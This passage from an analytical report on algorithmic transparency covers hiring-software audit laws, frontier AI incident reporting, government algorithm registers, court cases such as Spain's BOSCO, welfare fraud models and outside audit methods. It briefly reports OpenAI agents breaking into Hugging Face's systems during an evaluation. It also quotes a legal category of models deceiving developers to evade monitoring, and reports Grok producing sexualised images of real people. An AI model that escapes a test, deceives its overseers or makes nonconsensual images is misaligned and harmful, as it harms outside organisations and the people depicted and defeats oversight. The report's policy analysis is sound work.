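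The chance of getting caught is harder to estimate, and the table below rests on four assumptions:

- Somebody complains about 5% of employers that break the law in a given year. This number is invented for the example.
- At first only a quarter of complaints reach the department. This comes from the Comptroller's test calls, and treats every complaint as a call to 311.
- The department at first confirms one breach in 17. This borrows the ratio between its own findings and the Comptroller's, although a missing audit may be easier or harder to spot than a bad one.
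- The city always charges the maximum fine for a full year, which is improbable for a department that prefers education.

| Situation | Complaint made | Complaint arrives | Breach confirmed | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement as the Comptroller found it | 5% | 25% | 1 in 17 | about $400 |
| All complaints arrive | 5% | 100% | 1 in 17 | about $1,600 |
| All complaints arrive and the city confirms every breach | 5% | 100% | 100% | about $27,300 |

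The last column also shows the most that such an employer would pay for an audit. An outside expert probably could not examine a year of applications for $400, though an employer that shares its vendor's audit may pay only a small part of the cost. $27,300 might be enough for an audit. Better handling of complaints would therefore deter employers more than doubling the fine, which would raise the $400 only to about $800.

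Even the figure in the third row may be too low for an employer that expects a bad result, because the employer has to add the likely cost of discrimination claims to the price of the audit. It might also prefer not to test at all. Other employers comply for reasons that the calculation leaves out, such as concern for their reputation or a cautious legal department, and those reasons probably explain many of the existing reports.

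### The frontier AI laws

Three US states have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Unlike Local Law 144, these laws require developers to report incidents.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal that a company failed to report something. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

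New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report an incident within 72 hours. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

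These fines are far larger than New York City's, but the companies they apply to are also far larger. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest ones. A developer can also be fined only if the law covers what happened.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents took place in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later called the break-in a "warning shot", but according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, it did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty. The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 lists four kinds:

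- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes to them or theft of them, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

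If agents get out of a test and enter another company's computers but nobody is hurt, the event does not count as a loss of control under this law, and it counts as a catastrophe only if the damage is enormous. The last item on the list comes closest to covering this because it doesn't require injury, but it does require deception aimed at the developer and evidence of greater catastrophic risk, and it excludes some behaviour during evaluations.

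That exclusion is sensible because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a duty to report every instance would discourage testing and overwhelm the state with reports. It makes less sense once a test has affected someone outside it. SB 53 currently requires reports mostly after people have been hurt, although a regulator could learn from a serious near miss before anyone is hurt. RAISE's shorter deadline would not help with an event that the law does not define as an incident.

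### Whether better laws would solve the problem

Defenders of mandated transparency can reply that these are faults of drafting and enforcement, which lawmakers can correct. Much of the evidence supports this reply, and none of the following changes needs a scientific breakthrough. California could add unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems to its list of incidents, with an exception for trivial cases. New York City could make sure it answers its telephones. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws, including a public collection of all audits, a standard machine-readable format, tests for a wider range of groups, and permanent copies of old reports.

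Restaurant hygiene grades are the usual example of disclosure that worked, and Diakopoulos cited inspection scores as one such case. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced grade cards in restaurant windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers paid attention to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

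Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the last finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital records and reports of infectious disease, and it did not hold up. They found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades were introduced, and that illness fell as the outbreak passed, which made the grades look effective. Ho had earlier shown in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so diners learned almost nothing from the grade. Grades may still make kitchens cleaner, but the evidence that they keep people out of hospital is weak.

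Mine safety is a stronger case. Since 2010, US mine owners listed on the stock market have had to include their safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared the listed owners' mines with those of other owners and found that this requirement reduced safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%, even though the records were already public.

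In both industries, a public inspector collects the information and knows where the restaurants and mines are. The inspector's role is what makes a restaurant's window card believable. New York City has no list of employers that use hiring software, and those employers hire the auditors who produce the information about them. Most also lease the software from vendors, and Local Law 144 does not require vendors to arrange an audit.

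A modest fix would be to require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses software to score or rank applicants, even if it thinks the law does not cover it. Employers could then no longer conceal their use of such software by staying silent, and a false declaration would itself be a breach. The city would know which employers to inspect, and researchers could work out what share of them comply. Someone would still have to check the declarations, which takes money, expertise and a willingness to look for violations before anyone complains. The third premise is therefore right about a legal duty on its own, but it would be wrong if it meant that no legal duty can work. New York's law has already produced 116 audits that outsiders can scrutinise.

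## When the organisation is a government

Public bodies also use algorithms, for example to award benefits, look for fraud and match job seekers with vacancies. They have some of the same reasons for secrecy as companies, but no sceptical customers who might press them to disclose or go elsewhere.

Governments can face political embarrassment. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes a Dutch scandal in which an algorithm played a leading role. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned. Fear of a similar scandal might lead officials to invite scrutiny early, or to avoid it for as long as they can.

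Officials who look for fraud also worry that disclosure would help fraudsters. The Dutch social affairs ministry used a system called SyRI to search government records for likely benefit and tax fraud. When campaigners asked for its risk indicators, the ministry replied that disclosing them would show lawbreakers which data to concentrate on, according to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

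Many agencies also use software owned by vendors. The US Freedom of Information Act lets people request federal records, but its trade secrets exemption can cover a vendor's code. Tow Center's *Transparency*, a chapter of Diakopoulos's report, mentions that some government code is decades old, and that an investigator who obtains it may need equally old hardware to run it.

On the other hand, governments have two duties that most companies lack. They usually have to give reasons when they decide against someone, and freedom of information laws require them to answer requests from outsiders. CK could ask Dun & Bradstreet only about her own score, whereas anyone in Spain can ask a ministry for the program it applies to everybody, without giving a reason. These duties give outsiders a claim that a court can enforce, though they may not make officials any more willing to disclose.

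### Public registers of algorithms

People can't ask about a system they don't know exists, so some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. In November 2021 the UK introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe what a tool does, how it works and how it affects decisions.

Ministers announced in February 2024 that departments would have to use the standard. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, says it became mandatory in 2025 for central departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies at some distance from ministers). The article reports 125 published records as of about April 2026. The government's search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, lists 37 organisations, including the Home Office, the Department for Work and Pensions and two police forces.

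The government met its end-of-2025 target of publishing a record of every relevant tool that departments had identified by March. But the target excluded arm's-length bodies, and departments identified their own tools, so outsiders can't tell what share of the government's algorithms the 125 records cover.

New York State's register shows how large the gaps can be. Agencies reported their own systems, and the state published the first inventory on 30 December 2025. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had publicly reported any AI that could directly affect the public. Those agencies listed 19 programs, ranging from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people.

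The inventory left out several known systems. The Department of Motor Vehicles reported two tools but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. The State Police did not appear, although contract records show that it uses Dataminr, an AI threat monitor that another state agency had listed. Chatbots at seven or more county social services departments were also missing.

Some of these gaps may be legitimate. Agencies can ask to withhold a system for privacy or safety reasons, and the state's technology office has not said how many did so. The office did not validate the entries, and its director told a budget hearing that the list was probably smaller than it should be. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing system was withheld, fell outside the definition or was forgotten. Similarly, they cannot tell why an employer has posted no audit under Local Law 144.

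Definitions also complicate Diakopoulos's example of a government reporting on itself, the US data-mining law of 2007. The law requires agencies to describe the purpose, technology and data sources of their data mining, and to assess its effectiveness and its effect on privacy. But it covers only searches for patterns that might indicate terrorism or crime, and leaves out searches that start from a particular person. In 2012 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported no data mining. That may have been literally true, both because of the law's narrow definition and because the report covered only the Office itself, while Snowden's documents described the National Security Agency. But the report would have badly misled anyone who wanted to know what US intelligence agencies were doing.

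Even when a government publishes information, people may not be able to use it. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many of these statements are hard to find or contain little of substance.

### Spain's BOSCO case

Spain offers vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. Since late 2017, electricity companies have checked applicants with BOSCO, government software that returns a green or red flag. The companies must follow the result, and a rejected applicant gets no explanation.

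Rejected applicants complained to Civio, a non-profit that monitors Spanish public bodies. One was a retired widow who should have qualified even with an income above the usual limit, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) by FSFE, which campaigns for free software. In 2019, only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) blamed this on the software, the complicated process and the lack of information about rejections.

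Civio asked for the source code in 2018. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council told the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code. Civio sued and lost in 2021, then lost an appeal in 2024. On 11 September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court reversed these decisions and ordered the state to provide the code.

A specification would not have been enough to check the program, because it describes what a program is meant to do. Suppose the rules give the discount to people who have a low income *or* a certain kind of pension, but a programmer writes *and*. The specification would still look correct while the program rejected thousands of people who qualified. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) accepts the general point that a description of BOSCO's functions was not enough to check whether its instructions followed the law.

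The court agreed that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO, which Civio conceded at the hearing. But the transparency law requires officials to weigh the harm from disclosure against the public interest, and the court found the harm small. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, whereas the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty and was not competing with anyone. The state could also limit misuse by making Civio promise confidentiality or by restricting what it did with the code.

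Security was the harder question. Government experts had warned that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach linked databases, which held tax records and information about disabilities and gender violence. The Supreme Court could not reopen the lower courts' findings of fact, so it accepted that disclosure carried some risk. But the experts' argument applied to any program, so if it were enough on its own to justify refusal, no one could obtain source code under the transparency law.

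The lower court had not weighed this risk against the benefits of disclosure. The Supreme Court weighed it against the public's interest in checking a program that decided whether poor households got help and could repeat a mistake many times. It noted that the code itself contained no personal data, that the experts had not described the danger specifically enough, and that outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses the owner has missed. Spain had already published the code of its Covid-19 contact-tracing app.

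The duty to give reasons also influenced the ruling. Spanish law applies this duty to automated decisions, and BOSCO's reasons existed only in its code. The state argued that the program was just a tool, but the companies had to follow its results. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (Boix Palop, 2026) describes this "mere tool" argument as a traditional defence of Spanish public bodies. The court added that public access mattered more because Spain had no independent authority to check such programs. A government that created one might have a better argument for keeping code confidential.

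Boix Palop would go further and treat a program that determines official decisions like a regulation, which the state must publish without being asked. Other Spanish lawyers think such programs are more like individual administrative decisions. The Supreme Court did not accept that BOSCO was legally either one, so its ruling helps people who ask for code but does not create a general duty to publish it. The copyright reasoning may also be weaker where a private vendor owns the program and sells it to other customers.

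Civio won, but it said in its report on 2025 that it was still waiting for the code at the end of the year.

### When a vendor owns the algorithm

When deciding which teachers to dismiss, the Houston school district in Texas used scores from EVAAS, a system that estimates how much each teacher improves pupils' test results. The software company SAS owned EVAAS and treated its workings as a trade secret. Several teachers and their union sued the district because they could not check the scores.

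The teachers' strongest claim concerned procedural due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes away something such as a protected job. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected their other main claims but allowed this one to go to trial. A known mistake could go uncorrected because, as the district had acknowledged, correcting one teacher's score would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores.

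The judge did not require SAS to reveal its trade secrets. If secret scores prevented a fair procedure, the district would have to stop using them to dismiss teachers. The parties settled later that year, before a trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while the scores remained unverifiable.

This kind of lawsuit avoids the trade secret problem that can defeat an information request, because the government must either explain a decision or stop using the method behind it. But someone with a legally protected interest has to bring the case, and the public may learn very little. The Houston teachers, for example, gained protection from the scores without finding out whether the scores were right.

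### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

BOSCO applies fixed rules, so a reader can compare its code with the law. A machine-learning model learns its rules from data, so an investigator usually needs the trained model and some data to understand how it treats people. Lighthouse Reports obtained such material from two Dutch cities in very different ways.

Starting in 2017, Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model took 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments. Reporters writing on the Pulitzer Center's website said that Accenture promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" and that a Rotterdam alderman said neither the input nor the output was biased. The city later told Lighthouse Reports that it had never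 run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

The law gave the reporters reason to expect answers to the information requests they sent to governments across Europe, but gathering what they needed took nearly two years. Rotterdam was the only city to supply its model file, after a year of negotiation, according to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023). City officials then accidentally released the training data in the source code of some charts.

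With the model and the data, journalists at Lighthouse Reports could rebuild the system, test it themselves, and examine the choice of inputs and other design decisions as well as the scores (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Their joint investigation with WIRED found that the model was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. They published their findings in March 2023, but Rotterdam had already suspended the model in mid-2021 and was trying to update it. The city's auditor, the Rotterdam Court of Audit, had warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results. The journalists' findings therefore did not cause the suspension, but they gave the public much stronger evidence of what had been wrong.

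In January 2023 the same newsroom asked Amsterdam about Smart Check, a model to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. The city handed over its code and documentation at once. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* attributes this openness to the city's efforts to make the model fair. Amsterdam had tested for bias and was pleased with the results, so it had good news to reveal, like Milgrom's salesman.

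European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters' information request became a cooperative audit. The reporters sent their tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned totals.

The totals allowed the reporters to compare several meanings of fairness. These are the figures they give for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
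|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |

Of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 530, 177 of them wrongly. Of 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged about 346, 137 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants therefore faced more wrongful investigations, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Analysts of COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants, have disagreed over a similar conflict between measures. The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

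In Amsterdam, applicants with a non-Western nationality were initially almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. To reduce this gap, the city changed the training data to give more weight to past cases of Western nationals who had needed investigation and non-Western nationals who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. Afterwards the rates were nearly equal, though the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

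The improvement did not last. From June to August 2023 the city tried the new model on all incoming applications. This time Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was barely better than staff at finding applications that deserved one. In late November 2023 Amsterdam announced it would shelve the pilot, and it later abandoned the whole project.

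According to its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose cases better than a staff member. The city's earlier tests gave some support for these claims, and the entry included a plan to evaluate the method after the pilot. But anyone who relied on the register alone would have thought much better of Smart Check than its results in use justified.

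Each kind of access had a weakness. In Rotterdam the reporters could run any test they liked on the model and its training data, but these could not show how often the model wrongly flagged people in use. Amsterdam's figures covered a live pilot, but the reporters had to trust the staff who produced them. The city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some of its new figures differed from those in its own bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, and its results broadly matched unpublished city documents. Amsterdam also shared the pilot's embarrassing results.

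The two cities make the second premise less convincing as a rule about governments. Amsterdam willingly gave outsiders information they needed. But France's social security agency and Rotterdam admitted to Lighthouse Reports that they had never tested their models for bias, and agencies in earlier investigations had delayed for months or years. People subject to a city's welfare system can't choose to live under a more open city government.

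### Whether governments can enforce disclosure on themselves

New York State will soon require AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it can't produce a complete list of its own systems. In June 2026 its technology office also dropped a rule that would have made certain agencies assess the risks of AI tools jointly with the office, and those agencies now assess them largely on their own. An agency that writes the rules, decides whether they apply to it and checks its own answers has the same conflict of interest as a company that does these things.

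Defenders of government can reply that a government is made up of several organisations. A ministry does not control the courts, the legislature or the public auditor, and any of them can force it to answer. A company has no equivalent inside it, since even an internal auditor ultimately works for the same owners.

Public auditors provide the best evidence for this reply, because they can investigate without waiting for a complaint. The New York State Comptroller warned in April 2025 that the state's planned inventory would miss some AI systems, and the state revised its policy in response to the Comptroller's findings. In 2026 the same office reported that New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city still had no complete inventory. Auditors can embarrass an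 agency by publishing such findings, but they usually cannot make it act.

Legislatures can create stronger duties, but they have to negotiate with the executive that will carry them out. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who introduced New York's law on agencies' use of AI, blames the governor for weakening its transparency provisions. The final version lets the state redact details from the public inventory. New York City's council required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026. By late summer the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

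The BOSCO ruling shows that judges will sometimes issue binding orders against their own government. But the transparency council and two lower courts had first sided with the ministry on the code, though the council later changed its view and withdrew from the case. Civio needed enough money to pursue the case for seven years, and then had to wait for the state to obey. Civio also counted 1,266 unheeded transparency rulings in Spain between 2015 and March 2025, 324 of them concerning the central government.

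The separation of powers therefore gives people a better chance of forcing disclosure from a government than from many companies, but it does not make the third premise false. The orders and findings came from official bodies, and outsiders often had to supply the complaint, the evidence or the lawsuit. In August 2026, *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reported that Civio's next project would use a €25,000 grant to ask other Spanish agencies for their algorithms, record how they resist the BOSCO ruling and choose two or three cases that could go to court.

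## Testing an algorithm without its owner's consent

Civio has spent more than seven years trying to get BOSCO's code. Many investigators never ask for code and instead test the system from outside. This approach relies on the fourth premise, that outside testing can establish enough. Investigators can show very firmly, for example, that hiring software treats two otherwise identical CVs differently because of the name at the top. They usually find it harder to show why, so much depends on choosing a question they can answer with outside evidence.

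### What each method observes

The simplest test is to give a system two inputs that match in every respect but one and compare the results. The method is older than hiring software. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with typically white names and 6.45% of those with typically Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the gap. But a name can suggest social class as well as race, so it is less clear what the employers were reacting to. Invented CVs may also differ from those real applicants send.

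Scraping means sending a website many queries, usually with an automatic script, and saving the answers. It works for prices, search results and anything else that a site shows to any visitor. Eticas warns that a site may notice the unusual traffic and respond to it differently than it would to customers. An auditor may also mistake the effect of the time of day for discrimination if a script collects prices for rich neighbourhoods in the morning and poor ones in the evening. The Instacart volunteers avoided this problem by filling their baskets at the same time.

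To audit a system that personalises what it shows, researchers often run sock-puppet accounts that imitate users and record how the system responds. Regulators also use this method. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, planned to set up fictional accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds in summer 2026 and observe what platforms recommended to those accounts, according to its *Transparency notice* (2026). Researchers control everything a sock-puppet account does, which makes comparisons clean. But the account lacks a real person's history, and whoever writes its script decides what kind of person it imitates.

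Two 2023 studies of YouTube show how results from simulated users can differ from those from real ones. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 sock puppets, which are scripts that pose as users, and found that YouTube steered them towards videos that matched their politics, especially if they were right-leaning. Annie Chen and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 American volunteers and found that most of those who watched extremist channels already held resentful views or subscribed to such channels. Both findings can be true, because a script that keeps clicking on recommendations shows where they can lead but doesn't measure how many people follow them.

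The volunteers in the second study donated data through a browser extension. Donated data reflects what real people see, but the people who volunteer may be unusual, and their own choices affect the results. If a man sees more job advertisements than a woman, the system may be treating them differently, or he may have been looking for a job.

People can also use their legal right to their own records, as CK did in Austria. Hundreds of files together can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in one person's file, and they come from the company's own systems. The company still decides what the files contain and how it labels them.

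Auditors can sometimes use a public record in place of data they can't get. Eticas wanted to examine VioGén, which Spanish authorities use to assess the risk facing victims of gender-based violence. Eticas could not get the VioGén database, so it used a public record of homicide victims and worked with a charity that interviewed women who had been through the system. Homicides are the most serious failures of such a tool, but they are a small and unrepresentative share of its cases.

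### From a suspicion to a published result

Suppose that testers suspect a company's hiring software of rejecting women more often than equally qualified men. They might proceed as follows:

1. **Choose a claim that outputs can settle.** "The software selects a CV less often when it carries a woman's name" is such a claim. "The company wants to hire men" is not.
2. **Fix the comparison.** The testers decide in advance which names to compare, what counts as selection and how large a gap would matter. If they make 20 independent comparisons between groups that the software treats identically, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap at the usual 5% level.
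3. **Sample.** They collect CVs that resemble those of real applicants and assign the names at random.
4. **Measure.** They record every answer, including errors and blanks, with its date. If an AI model sorts the answers, people check some of its work by hand.
5. **Rule out other explanations.** They submit the same CV twice under the same name to learn how much the answers vary anyway, and repeat the test on another day.
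6. **Publish.** They release the method, the data where privacy allows, and the limits of the result. Showing the company a draft first can catch mistakes.

Eticas wants testers to start earlier, by checking whether they can observe the system at all and whether the test is legal, because companies have closed testers' accounts and taken some testers to court.

Ruling out other explanations for a skewed result often takes the most ingenuity. An advertisement for drivers might reach more men than women because more men have the qualifications. In 2021 Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann controlled for this by running pairs of advertisements for jobs that had the same requirements but were at employers with different proportions of men and women. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, where most were women. If qualifications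 explained who saw the advertisements, both should have reached the same mix of people. On Facebook the Domino's advertisement reached a larger share of men than the Instacart one, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

### How many cases a test needs

A small test can miss a real difference. To plan one, auditors usually choose a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the size they have in mind. If the two selection rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

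*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For selection rates of 10% and 7%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0651) / 0.0009, or about 1,350 cases per group. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

| Selection rates | Gap | Cases needed per group |
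|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 5 points | about 430 |
| 10% and 7% | 3 points | about 1,350 |
| 10% and 8% | 2 points | about 3,200 |
| 10% and 8.5% | 1.5 points | about 5,850 |
| 10% and 9% | 1 point | about 13,500 |

The 8% row is exactly at the four-fifths threshold, so detecting a gap at that threshold would take about 6,400 CVs in total. Bertrand and Mullainathan had more than 2,400 per group, which was more than enough to detect a gap of just over three points.

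With only 200 cases per group, testers would have about a 19% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 10% and 7%. If they found no difference, a company could not fairly cite the result as evidence that its software treats the groups alike. The Instacart audit likewise had too few shoppers to rule out a modest link between prices and race or income.

Pairing can reduce the number of CVs needed. Suppose the testers send both versions of a CV to each employer, and 5% of employers select both, 5% select only the man and 2% select only the woman. The selection rates are still 10% for the man and 7% for the woman, but only the employers that treat the two differently provide information about the gap, and about 610 pairs are enough. That is roughly 1,220 CVs, compared with 2,700 for separate groups.

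A gap in a randomised test like this shows that the name changed the outcome, but not why. The software might be using sex as an input, it might have learned from past hiring that favoured men, or the employer might have chosen a setting that magnifies a small difference in scores. Each of these problems needs a different fix, and sending more CVs would not show which one is present. Without random assignment, testers can also attribute a gap to the wrong trait, as ProPublica did when it mistook the effect of donation history for an effect of age in the Obama campaign's emails.

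### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known outside test of commercial AI. It tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly people with lighter skin, so an overall accuracy figure could hide failures on people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, classified them by sex and skin type, and sent them to all three services.

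Microsoft's software had the lowest overall error rate, at 6.3%, followed by Face++ at 10.0% and IBM at 12.1%. For men with lighter skin, all three error rates were below 1%. For women with darker skin, they were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, in the same order. Only about 270 photographs showed women with darker skin, but the gap was too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

The test could not show why the software made more errors on dark-skinned women. Too few dark-skinned women in the training photographs would explain it, but Buolamwini and Gebru could not see the training data. Parliamentary portraits are also clearer than many of the pictures such software processes in use, so the error rates might be different on those pictures.

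The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested facial recognition regularly for years without measuring demographic differences, according to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022). When NIST measured them in 2019, it found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Outsiders had raised the question first, although NIST had the vendors' cooperation and far more photographs.

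### Uber drivers' own records

Uber's UK drivers used to know what share of each fare the company kept, most recently 25%. In 2023 Uber introduced "dynamic" pricing, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately, and stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid. It also bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Uber that the researchers describe as non-consensual. They had no legal power over Uber themselves, so they worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests records on drivers' behalf under data protection law. A typical request produced 40 to 45 files. In all, 258 drivers contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, and 15 drivers joined a workshop that helped to choose the audit's questions.

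The records included passengers' fares but no number linking a fare to the driver's pay for the same trip, so the researchers matched fares to pay by time. For about a year from February 2022, the original fare column no longer contained what the passenger had paid. The researchers therefore had no figures for Uber's share in the year just before dynamic pricing.

Under dynamic pricing, Uber's average share was still 25%, much as the company had said, but this stable average concealed both the variation between trips and a rise in what Uber kept per hour. The median share was 29%, and Uber kept more than half of some fares and lost money on others. Its share tended to be larger on expensive trips, on which drivers earned less per minute. Before its other costs, Uber kept £11.70 for each hour a driver spent on a trip between March 2023 and October 2024, up 38% from £8.47 between January 2020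 and February 2022.

The effect on drivers' pay is less certain. In the year after the change, average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 if time spent waiting for jobs counts as work, as an employment tribunal had decided. On Uber's definition, which leaves out waiting, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Among 114 drivers with records for both the year before and the year after, the average fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, with 93 earning less and 21 earning more.

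Following the same drivers removes the effect of newcomers but not of changes in traffic, demand or the number of drivers on the road. No comparison group kept the old pricing, and Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the new pricing's effect on pay. The drivers also volunteered, perhaps because they already had a grievance. Trips by the same driver resemble each other, so the sample for a question about drivers in general is 258 people out of about 100,000, however many trips they made.

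### Counting Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could collect and count them.

In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used one of Google's AI models to classify a collection of images and checked 100 of them by hand. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, written for the New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) similarly used two AI models and a manual check. They also reported a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. TechSpot reported a much higher figure from a researcher named Oh. The Guardian described a study of users' requests by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin.

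| Count | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children |
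| Oh | Grok's images in early January | 85% were sexualised |
| Trinity College researcher | About 500 posts | Nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors |

Chance explains almost none of the disagreement, because the margin of error around 65% in a random sample of 20,000 is less than one percentage point. The figures differ mainly because they measure different things. The newspaper was deliberately conservative and counted only women, whereas the CCDH included men and children and treated any picture of a person in swimwear as sexualised. The Trinity College figure covers requests, which Grok may not always have fulfilled.

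Sampling error matters more for the rarest and most serious category, sexualised images of children. The CCDH found 101 of these in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000, based on a total that The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives as 4.6 million images. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages would widen that range.

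Even the conservative count implies 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The counts do not measure how many of the images were illegal, which can depend on whether the person shown had consented.

The DSA requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but X's reports on these assessments were much less informative. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

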